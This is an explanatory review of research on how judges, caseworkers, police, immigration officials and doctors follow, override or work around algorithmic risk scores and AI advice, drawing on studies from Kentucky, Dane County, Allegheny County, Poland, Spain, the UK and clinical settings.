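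### From twelve questions to a recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the scoring method that Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013. After an arrest, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and answered 12 yes-or-no questions. The state had used its own past cases to set a fixed number of points for each answer. A pending case added 7 points and an earlier conviction for escape added 3. Having no verified local address, a missed court date, misdemeanour convictions, or a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each. The other six questions were worth 1 point each. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

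A man with a pending case, a missed court date, some misdemeanour convictions and no verified address scores 7 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13, which is moderate. With one old felony conviction he would score 14, which is high. The officer phoned the judge and gave the risk level but not the points, so the judge could not tell a 13 from a 6. She then set bail within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

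Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges received only the defendant's risk level. A new state law, House Bill 463, then added a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been allowing release without money in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature chose 14, which called for much more lenient bail, and the scoring formula had no bearing on that choice.

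Most tools in use are about this simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, concludes that most rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. It cites a 2021 review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy, measured by the "area under the curve", ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that, given one defendant who will miss court or be arrested again and one who won't, the tools rank the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Scores this accurate are informative, but they leave plenty of room for a judge to improve on them.

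### Same scores, new recommendations

Kentucky changed the recommendations but not the scoring, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. She used more than 130,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Her comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who got bail without a money condition rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, so Dahl's M for the recommendation is about 0.15. On these figures, judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly half the cases it covered.

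Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff. After the law took effect, those just below it were 13.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Some of that gap had other causes, because defendants below the cutoff also had a milder label and fewer of them had felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.1 points. She estimates that the recommendation itself accounted for the other 7.6 points in these borderline cases.

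The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some may have started hearing levels only then. Albright estimates that judges had already been consulting them in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for the other cases lowers her figure from 7.6 points to 6.2. She also found that lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 points among people with a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero, whom any judge would recognise as low risk without a label.

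Why would judges respond to a recommendation that contained no new information about the defendant? Albright's answer is blame. In her model, a judge demands money for release when

chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct.

"Misconduct" here means missing a court date or being arrested again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left side is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the right side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation from the legislature halves the blame she would face, the right side falls to 0.8 and she releases him without it, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. The data fit this account but don't prove it. Some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. The effort of disagreeing probably mattered less than it does in offices that require written justifications, because a Kentucky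 judge could override the recommendation by saying a couple of words like "flight risk" over the phone.

Stevenson (2018), who studied the Kentucky law before Albright did, found that the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Albright's data end in the summer of 2013, when Kentucky switched to another tool. She also measured bail terms rather than who left jail. Some defendants pay bail and go home, so a large change in bail terms can produce a much smaller change in the number of people in jail.

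### Do judges improve on the score?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges make better decisions when they depart from the advice. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report recommended detention if the second score was 6, as it was in about 16% of cases. Judges generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes.

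Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. The score also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation. The drop is close to Kentucky's 13.7 points, a little over half of which came from the recommendation alone.

Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. They followed its recommendation in 82% of all cases, but that is weak evidence of deference because the algorithm usually recommended release and judges in this city released most defendants anyway.

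A judge may override the algorithm because she agrees about who is risky but accepts less risk than its designers did, or because she thinks it has misjudged the person. Angelova and colleagues isolated the second reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. A judge who accepted the algorithm's ranking and differed only in strictness would have released the same 80. Any difference in misconduct between the two groups therefore reflects her choice of whom to release.

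Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their records show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

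Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is imprecise (standard error of 14 points). Random release would have done better because the defendants whom judges released were, on average, slightly riskier than defendants overall. Of those released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released.

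The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm overall may still have been right in many of the cases where she departed from it. The result also depends on this city's legal rule that bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent crimes, which makes it unlikely that the weaker judges were just worrying about more serious crimes.

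The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for apparently similar defendants, so a court that monitored override rates could not tell them apart. Experience, party and a law degree made no detectable difference, though former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges. The two groups seem to differ in how they use facts that the algorithm ignores. Weaker judges gave a lot of weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, weaker judges attached more importance to race and other demographic facts, while stronger judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

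Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release defendants. Fifteen percent of judges did so less than 40% of the time, while 22% did so more than 70% of the time. Judges with high follow rates released over three times as many defendants as those with low rates, but recidivism did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges with low follow rates could release more people without harming public safety.

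That may well be right, but the comparison is not evidence that the tool caused the extra releases, because it reflects how lenient the judges are more than how much the advice influences them. A judge counts as following a recommendation to release whenever she releases the person, so one who has always been lenient will have a high follow rate even if she never reads the score.

### A trial that withheld the score

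Dane County, Wisconsin, removed this ambiguity by showing judges the advice in some cases and withholding it in others. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), describes a two-and-a-half-year trial in which a random half of eligible defendants received a Public Safety Assessment (PSA). This widely used tool scores people on their age and criminal history. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The first paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), calls it the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

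Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. Judges went against the tool in slightly over 30% of cases. Seeing its recommendation raised their agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points, so nearly all of the agreement would have occurred even if judges had not seen the recommendation.

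The advice probably matters most when the judge is undecided. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in the county for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The court official called it a "close call" and followed the assessment, ordering the signature bond.

Showing judges the recommendation did not make their decisions measurably more accurate, but this is weak evidence that it didn't help. If about half of the 1,891 cases came with the assessment, a shift of 5.6 points is about 50 changed decisions. Even if most of those were improvements, the overall error rate would hardly move.

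Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool deciding alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. The two teams asked different questions, so this finding need not contradict the mid-Atlantic result. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm each judge's own release rate and tested only whether it ranked people better than the judge did. The Dane County comparison used the tool's recommendations unchanged, and their cutoff was harsher than the judges' own practice. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The tools also differed, since the mid-Atlantic city had built its own from local cases and updated it several times.

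Dane County began giving the assessment to all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, before the first paper appeared. The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), is dated four years later.

### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Bail judges are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Sentencing judges may also weigh punishment, deterrence and mercy, so they have more legitimate reasons to disagree with a risk score. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the tool's influence on judges decreased over time. Their simulation suggests that if judges had always followed its recommendations for diversion,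 there would have been fewer people sent to prison and shorter sentences, but slightly more reoffending.

Some of the overrides in Virginia seem to reflect a disagreement about values. Young people reoffend more often, so risk scores rate them as higher risk, but many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, notes that strict adherence to the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and that judges prevented some of this by departing from it. Those departures raised the reoffending rate, but that alone doesn't make them errors.

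Pruss's own study looked at Pennsylvania, which introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020 after ten years of preparation. She interviewed 15 criminal court judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentencing. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and she thinks those who did probably knew more about such tools than most of their colleagues did.

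Pruss attributes this to the way the state built and introduced the tool. Distrust of algorithms doesn't explain it, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment were critical of the tool. Years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias, had led the commission to remove the controversial features one by one. An early version showed the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. In the final version, the judge sees a small box containing either "NA" or "Additional Information". The second message appears for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, so the judge can't tell from it which kind the defendant is. It recommends only that the judge seek more information, usually a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background.

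Counties already differed in how often their judges ordered these reports. The message recommends what judges would have done anyway in counties where they order the reports routinely, and it gives judges little reason to start in counties where they rarely do. Pruss also found problems with how the commission informed judges about the tool.

### Race and uneven overriding

In Kentucky, a bail recommendation made the treatment of Black and white defendants less equal, even though it was the same for everyone with a given score. Before the 2011 law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

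Differences in risk scores account for only part of the racial gap in lenient bail. Black defendants scored somewhat higher on average, so they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to receive lenient bail even if judges had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points. It also appeared among defendants with identical scores, across both the low and moderate ranges.

Albright finds that the racial difference came mostly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges accepting the recommendation for white defendants and overriding it for Black ones. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for all defendants. When she accounts for how much each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrinks by three quarters and is no longer statistically significant.

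Suppose a rural judge sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants and becomes 18 points more lenient towards all of them. A city judge sees 700 white and 300 Black defendants and becomes 5 points more lenient towards all of them. Neither judge treats the races differently, but across the two courts the rate of lenient bail rises by 12.5 points for white defendants and 6.9 points for Black defendants.

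Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect the recommendation to protect them less politically if a release goes wrong. That is possible, but those places are also less rural, and once she controls for this, the link with race is no longer statistically significant. Stevenson (2018) likewise found that the law had not changed racial disparities once she allowed courts to follow their own trends.

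Evidence on racial disparities from other places is mixed. In Virginia, Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect judges' bias. The Dane County trial found no effect on accuracy in any racial group. Anwar and colleagues report that racial disparities in detention fall as judges follow recommendations more often. Their finding is compatible with what happened in Kentucky. Judges who follow the same rule more closely will treat people with equal scores more equally within their own courts, but if only some courts adopt the rule, its benefits go mainly to the people who live there.

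### Why one court listens and another does not

The courts differed in how the advice reached the judge and in what else the judge had to go on.

| Court | How the advice arrives | Other voices | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011–2013 | By phone, with a named action | No prosecutor or defendant on the call | 15 points more lenient bail |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | In a report that judges read before the hearing | Prosecutor almost never present | Nearly 14 points at the cutoff |
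| Dane County, 2017–2019 | In a report, with a named action | Prosecution and defence both argue | 5.6 points more agreement |
| Pennsylvania, from 2020 | In a small text box, with no score | Pre-sentence report, if the judge orders one | None found |

These effects are not strictly comparable, because one is an average over most cases, another applies only near a cutoff, and a third measures agreement rather than leniency. Still, the advice had the most influence where it named an action and came when the judge had little else to rely on. That pattern makes sense, since a judge who has just heard two lawyers argue about the defendant has less use for a score.

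She may also defer to one of those lawyers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A risk score would have to compete with the advice such a judge already follows. If she ignores the score, the prosecutor may still have real authority over her decisions.

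The fading effects in Kentucky and Virginia may have a related cause. Both states used their tools to encourage leniency. A judge who follows lenient advice will eventually see someone she released commit a crime, but she never finds out if she detained someone who would have caused no trouble. She therefore sees mostly the cases where lenient advice failed, and that kind of experience produces algorithm aversion.

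Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that nothing so far suggests over-reliance. This is a fair description of the averages, though Kentucky's effect of 15 points would be large for most reforms, even if it was temporary. The conclusion is also limited to one kind of official using one kind of tool. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States, the tools are mostly simple checklists whose reasoning a judge can follow, and nobody can easily punish a judge for disagreeing with one.

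## How far do caseworkers and other front-line officials follow risk scores?

A judge who ignores a risk score rarely has to answer for it. A caseworker has a supervisor, a long queue of other cases and, often, software that records each time she overrides its recommendation. Some agencies also make her explain every override in writing. She may have as much formal authority over her cases as a judge, but using it is harder for her, so one would expect her to defer to the score more often.

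The published figures vary widely. Call screeners at an American child-welfare hotline rejected about a third of their software's strongest recommendations, while job counsellors in Poland changed fewer than one in a hundred. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limits that make people over-rely on automated systems, and neglected the policies, workplaces, professions and technology that shape how staff oversee them. These conditions certainly differed between the hotline and the job centres. But the Polish figure also leaves out the influence counsellors could have on a result through the answers they typed in, which explains part of the gap.

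### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most calls a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses administrative records about the children and adults involved, such as criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services, to estimate how likely the county is to remove each child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The screener sees the highest of these scores. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

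After the launch, a technical fault fed wrong values into some of the scores, often by replacing items in a family's history with zeros. Most of the resulting scoring errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with the decisions on 11,802 referrals. The fault made it possible to study how screeners responded to wrong scores in real child-abuse cases, where it would be unethical to introduce them deliberately.

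Screeners investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Of the families they visited in that band, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others.

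De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners could often tell when a score was wrong, but their data don't quite show that because they contain only final decisions. Screeners who never looked at the score and relied on the call and the family's records would produce much the same pattern, since the records still held the correct history.

The tool still had some influence on screeners. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated about 45% of all calls in both periods, so the tool changed which families received a visit rather than how many. If nothing else changed at the same time, Dahl's M for these high-risk calls is about 0.13, close to the effects researchers found among bail judges.

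However, among calls that should have carried the label, screeners were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. If the label had caused the whole rise, calls that wrongly lacked it should have been investigated less often. Perhaps the worst errors affected families with long histories, which screeners could easily see for themselves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could open the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The second advantage will not last, because new screeners learn the job using the tool.

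Workers and risk tools may each reduce racial disparities in the other's decisions. Cheng and colleagues (2022), who also studied Allegheny County, compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's own decisions would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared workers who had a tool with workers who had none. It found that access to the tool made workers' decisions more equal by reducing the excess of investigations among low-risk Black children. Both findings can hold if people and software make different mistakes, in which case each corrects some of the other's.

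### Half of one per cent in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a formula to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. About a third fell into the third profile, for which the job centres offered almost nothing, and they had no right of appeal. The formula used 24 answers. The computer already held eight of them, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The software then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

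Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report from a 2015 ministry letter that counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58% of all profiling cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. These figures are compatible because the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two. A counsellor could therefore know how to overrule the software and still do it only once or twice. The same researchers later put the rate of corrections at below 4%, which is higher but still very low.

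To change a profile, the counsellor had to type in a justification, and the software displayed a warning that all such changes were recorded and that the ministry could inspect them. Interviews averaged only 5.2 minutes in December 2014, so a justification that took three minutes to write would lengthen the average case by more than half. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. But Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label and still rejected a third of them, so an obstacle of this kind doesn't produce near-total agreement by itself.

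With an override rate of 0.58%, almost any fault in the formula will reach the people it affects. But an override rate alone doesn't show how often the formula changed a decision, and nobody recorded what the counsellors would first have chosen themselves. If they would have disagreed with the formula in 2% of cases, it changed only about 1.4% of decisions, but if they would have disagreed in 30%, it changed more than 29%.

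Other evidence makes the low end of that range unlikely. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. They had good reason, since *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) showed that the data about the unemployed were unreliable and that the formula's designers had fitted it to their prior assumptions. It is hard to believe that people who thought so little of the system would have independently reached its conclusion in more than 99% of cases.

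Many of them probably gave way, but some could get the result they wanted through what they recorded on the form. It listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor recorded "too much competition" if she thought a homeless man's only problem was his lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if she thought it was his hygiene. The two answers could lead to different scores. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, likewise found staff who criticised the algorithm and hesitated to overrule it, but worked around it without leaving a visible correction.

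Practice also varied from place to place. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's decision was final in many areas and one part of a broader assessment in others, so the national rate is a poor guide to any particular office. Institutions outside the job centres eventually overruled the system. Poland's audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis in 2018, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

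### Police and prisons in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again after she has reported him. The risk level guides how police protect her, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officials said that police accept the scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries New York Times reporting.

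The figure may be much older than that. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study, which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), an outside audit, gives the same percentage and cites a work by Zurita, quite possibly the same study. AlgorithmWatch says officers can raise a score by hand. If they cannot also lower it, the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the score was too high.

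According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, the audit found that officers raise the risk score even less often when they feel overworked. The audit's sample was not representative, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that some of the agreement comes from lack of time, because being busy gives officers no extra reason to believe a score is right.

The New York Times also found that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had scores of negligible or low risk. This doesn't show that officers would have done better alone, because nobody knows how many of the 55 women they would have placed at higher risk without the score. Killings are also rare compared with reports of violence, so even a good system will give some victims a low score. Police were still using VioGén when the article appeared in August 2024.

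In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. According to Euronews (2024), it uses 43 risk factors and had affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. The professionals who assess a prisoner can disagree with the tool, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. This description is too vague to compare with the Polish or Spanish rate. A judge considering parole typically receives the tool's conclusions in a report on the prisoner, so if prison staff defer to the tool, that can affect what the judge reads.

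Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the Catalan prisons' risk tool RisCanvi, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If the prisons' own professionals resemble those experts, some of them would have been stricter without the tool, and their agreement with it includes some deference. Many prisoners, though, had no valid assessment for staff to defer to. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, staff had not yet assessed 5,785 or had let their last assessment expire after six months.

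### When accepting takes less work than rejecting

Counsellors using the Polish software had to give a reason only if they changed its result. Immigration officials in the UK work with a similar imbalance. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which picks out migrants and recommends a decision or enforcement action for an official to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the system after a year of freedom of information requests, as it recounts in *Automating the hostile environment*.

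Officials using the interface have to tick boxes about their reasons and write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but they don't have to explain accepting one. This description comes from the immigration-law website EIN, which cites the Guardian's account of those training documents.

The Home Office says that people remain in charge. It told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool". The ICO's ruling, *Home Office* (2024), allowed the ministry to withhold parts of the rules behind the recommendations. Even if everything the ministry told the ICO is true, an official could still accept nearly every recommendation because accepting is quicker.

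The practical effect of the extra work is uncertain. It was weak in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, but their participants checked only ten figures each. An official who handles recommendations all day can avoid writing many explanations by accepting them, and a manager may read the ones she writes. The agency has legitimate reasons to ask for explanations, since it needs to know where the system goes wrong and whether staff reject recommendations arbitrarily. But because it asks only officials who reject a recommendation, its files will contain no explanations from those who accept one, whether they studied the case or never opened the file.

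IPIC also influences which cases officials act on first by returning them in a prioritised order, an effect that counting accepted recommendations would miss. A migrant near the top is more likely to face action soon than one near the bottom, even if officials carefully examine every recommendation they reach. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) describes the challenge Privacy International brought before the ICO that August over the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data by IPIC and a second tool.

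### Answers that officials choose before the score exists

Officials can also shape a score before anyone sees it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed the process in eight jurisdictions. Many of the interviewees were pretrial officers, who interview defendants in jail, fill in the risk tool and prepare the report that a judge reads at the bail hearing.

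Virginia's officers may override the tool's recommendation if they justify it in writing, but state guidelines tell them not to do so in more than 15% of cases. A low override rate may therefore reflect the limit as much as the officers' opinions. One officer thought nobody should override the tool, while another overrode it so often that the state questioned him. Officers can also describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report, which may sway the judge without counting as an override.

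Officers also have discretion over the answers they enter. Virginia's tool asks whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week, even if they paid no tax on the income, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The tool also asks about a history of drug abuse. One officer judged this from convictions, treatment and failed drug tests, while an officer elsewhere relied on conversation alone. Two defendants with the same work and drug histories could therefore receive different scores without either file recording an override.

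Some officers do this deliberately. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between recommending release and recommending detention, he would "go back and play with it", changing answers to see whether the result changed. Usually it didn't. When it did, he sometimes let the defendant have the better result if he thought it legitimate. The record then shows that the officer agreed with the tool, although the officer chose the outcome. The judge may then defer to the officer's opinion while believing that she is following a formula. Such changes also distort comparisons of defendants just above and just below a cutoff.

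Officials sometimes prevent a score from being produced. Virginia's tool depends on an interview with the defendant, and pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. A judge may take the missing score as a sign that the defendant would not cooperate.

Fear of blame affects these pretrial officers differently from Kentucky's bail judges, who could point to a lenient recommendation if a release went wrong. An officer might share the blame for the recommendation. One said he opposed release for anyone facing a rape charge, whatever the tool recommended, and preferred to "let the judge override me".

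An agency can remove some of this discretion by centralising the work. Kentucky now calculates its scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that requires no interview. Its officers still write reports on defendants, and Riley found that these give them considerable room to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Allegheny's tool also takes its inputs straight from administrative records, so a screener who disagrees with a score can't change it by adjusting her answers. She has to override it openly, which adds to the override rate. Polish counsellors entered two-thirds of the answers themselves, so the 0.58% override rate leaves out any disagreement they resolved by adjusting those answers.

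## How often do doctors follow or override AI advice?

Doctors dismiss about four in five of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about possible drug interactions. But when researchers gave radiologists wrong readings of mammograms, even the most experienced got fewer than half of those images right. Doctors have the same formal authority over the patient in both settings. Much of the contrast comes from how often the advice is a false alarm, how hard it is to check, and how experienced the doctor is. Some of it also comes from how researchers count overrides.

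### Why doctors dismiss most drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's other drugs and shows a warning if a database lists the combination as risky. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning by clicking past it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a meta-analysis still awaiting peer review, found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

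A doctor can override an alert and still act on it, so these rates may understate the software's influence. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital and found that doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient "as recommended" (33%) and that they would adjust the dose "as recommended" (27.1%). If they did what they said, they followed some of the advice in about 63% of all alerts, including the 8% they didn't override. That figure probably overstates the software's influence, because a doctor in a hurry can pick any reason that dismisses the alert, and some would have monitored the patient without the alert.

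False alarms are the usual explanation for high override rates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how they can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also miss the alerts that matter. Suppose a doctor sees 40 alerts a day and one in 20 concerns a real danger. If she spends 30 seconds on each, she needs 20 minutes to find two. If she overrides them all unread, she is right 95% of the time. She will seldom learn from her mistakes, because many patients who take a risky combination come to no harm. A bail judge gets more feedback, since lenient advice sometimes fails visibly when followed.

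Some overrides reflect knowledge rather than habit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these alerts, a much higher share than for ordinary drug interaction warnings. They accepted 40% of the alerts about patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 96% of the others. Doctors have reason to doubt a warning about a drug the patient has already tolerated, although some may have just been renewing an old prescription.

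It is hard to say whether doctors override advice too often. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, which suggests that researchers apply very different standards. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed looked at what happened to patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review, describes the benefit of such software to patients as unproven.

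### Wrong readings of mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results in the first two columns of figures below. The other two columns are calculated from them.

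| Radiologists | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Fall, in points | Fall as a share of all 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 18% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 17% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 11% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the drops in accuracy show how much worse they did with wrong advice than with correct advice, not how much worse they did than with no advice. Correct suggestions may have made them more accurate than they would have been alone. If so, part of each drop reflects the loss of that help rather than harm from wrong advice.

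*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI advice. Correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

This deference may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. A hospital might therefore see similar errors if it replaced the software with a fallible colleague.

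### The pathologists' 7%

Pathologists look far more resistant. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more fully the experiment that tested pathology experts under time pressure. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with a real AI's figure on the screen. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

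In 560 assessments with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

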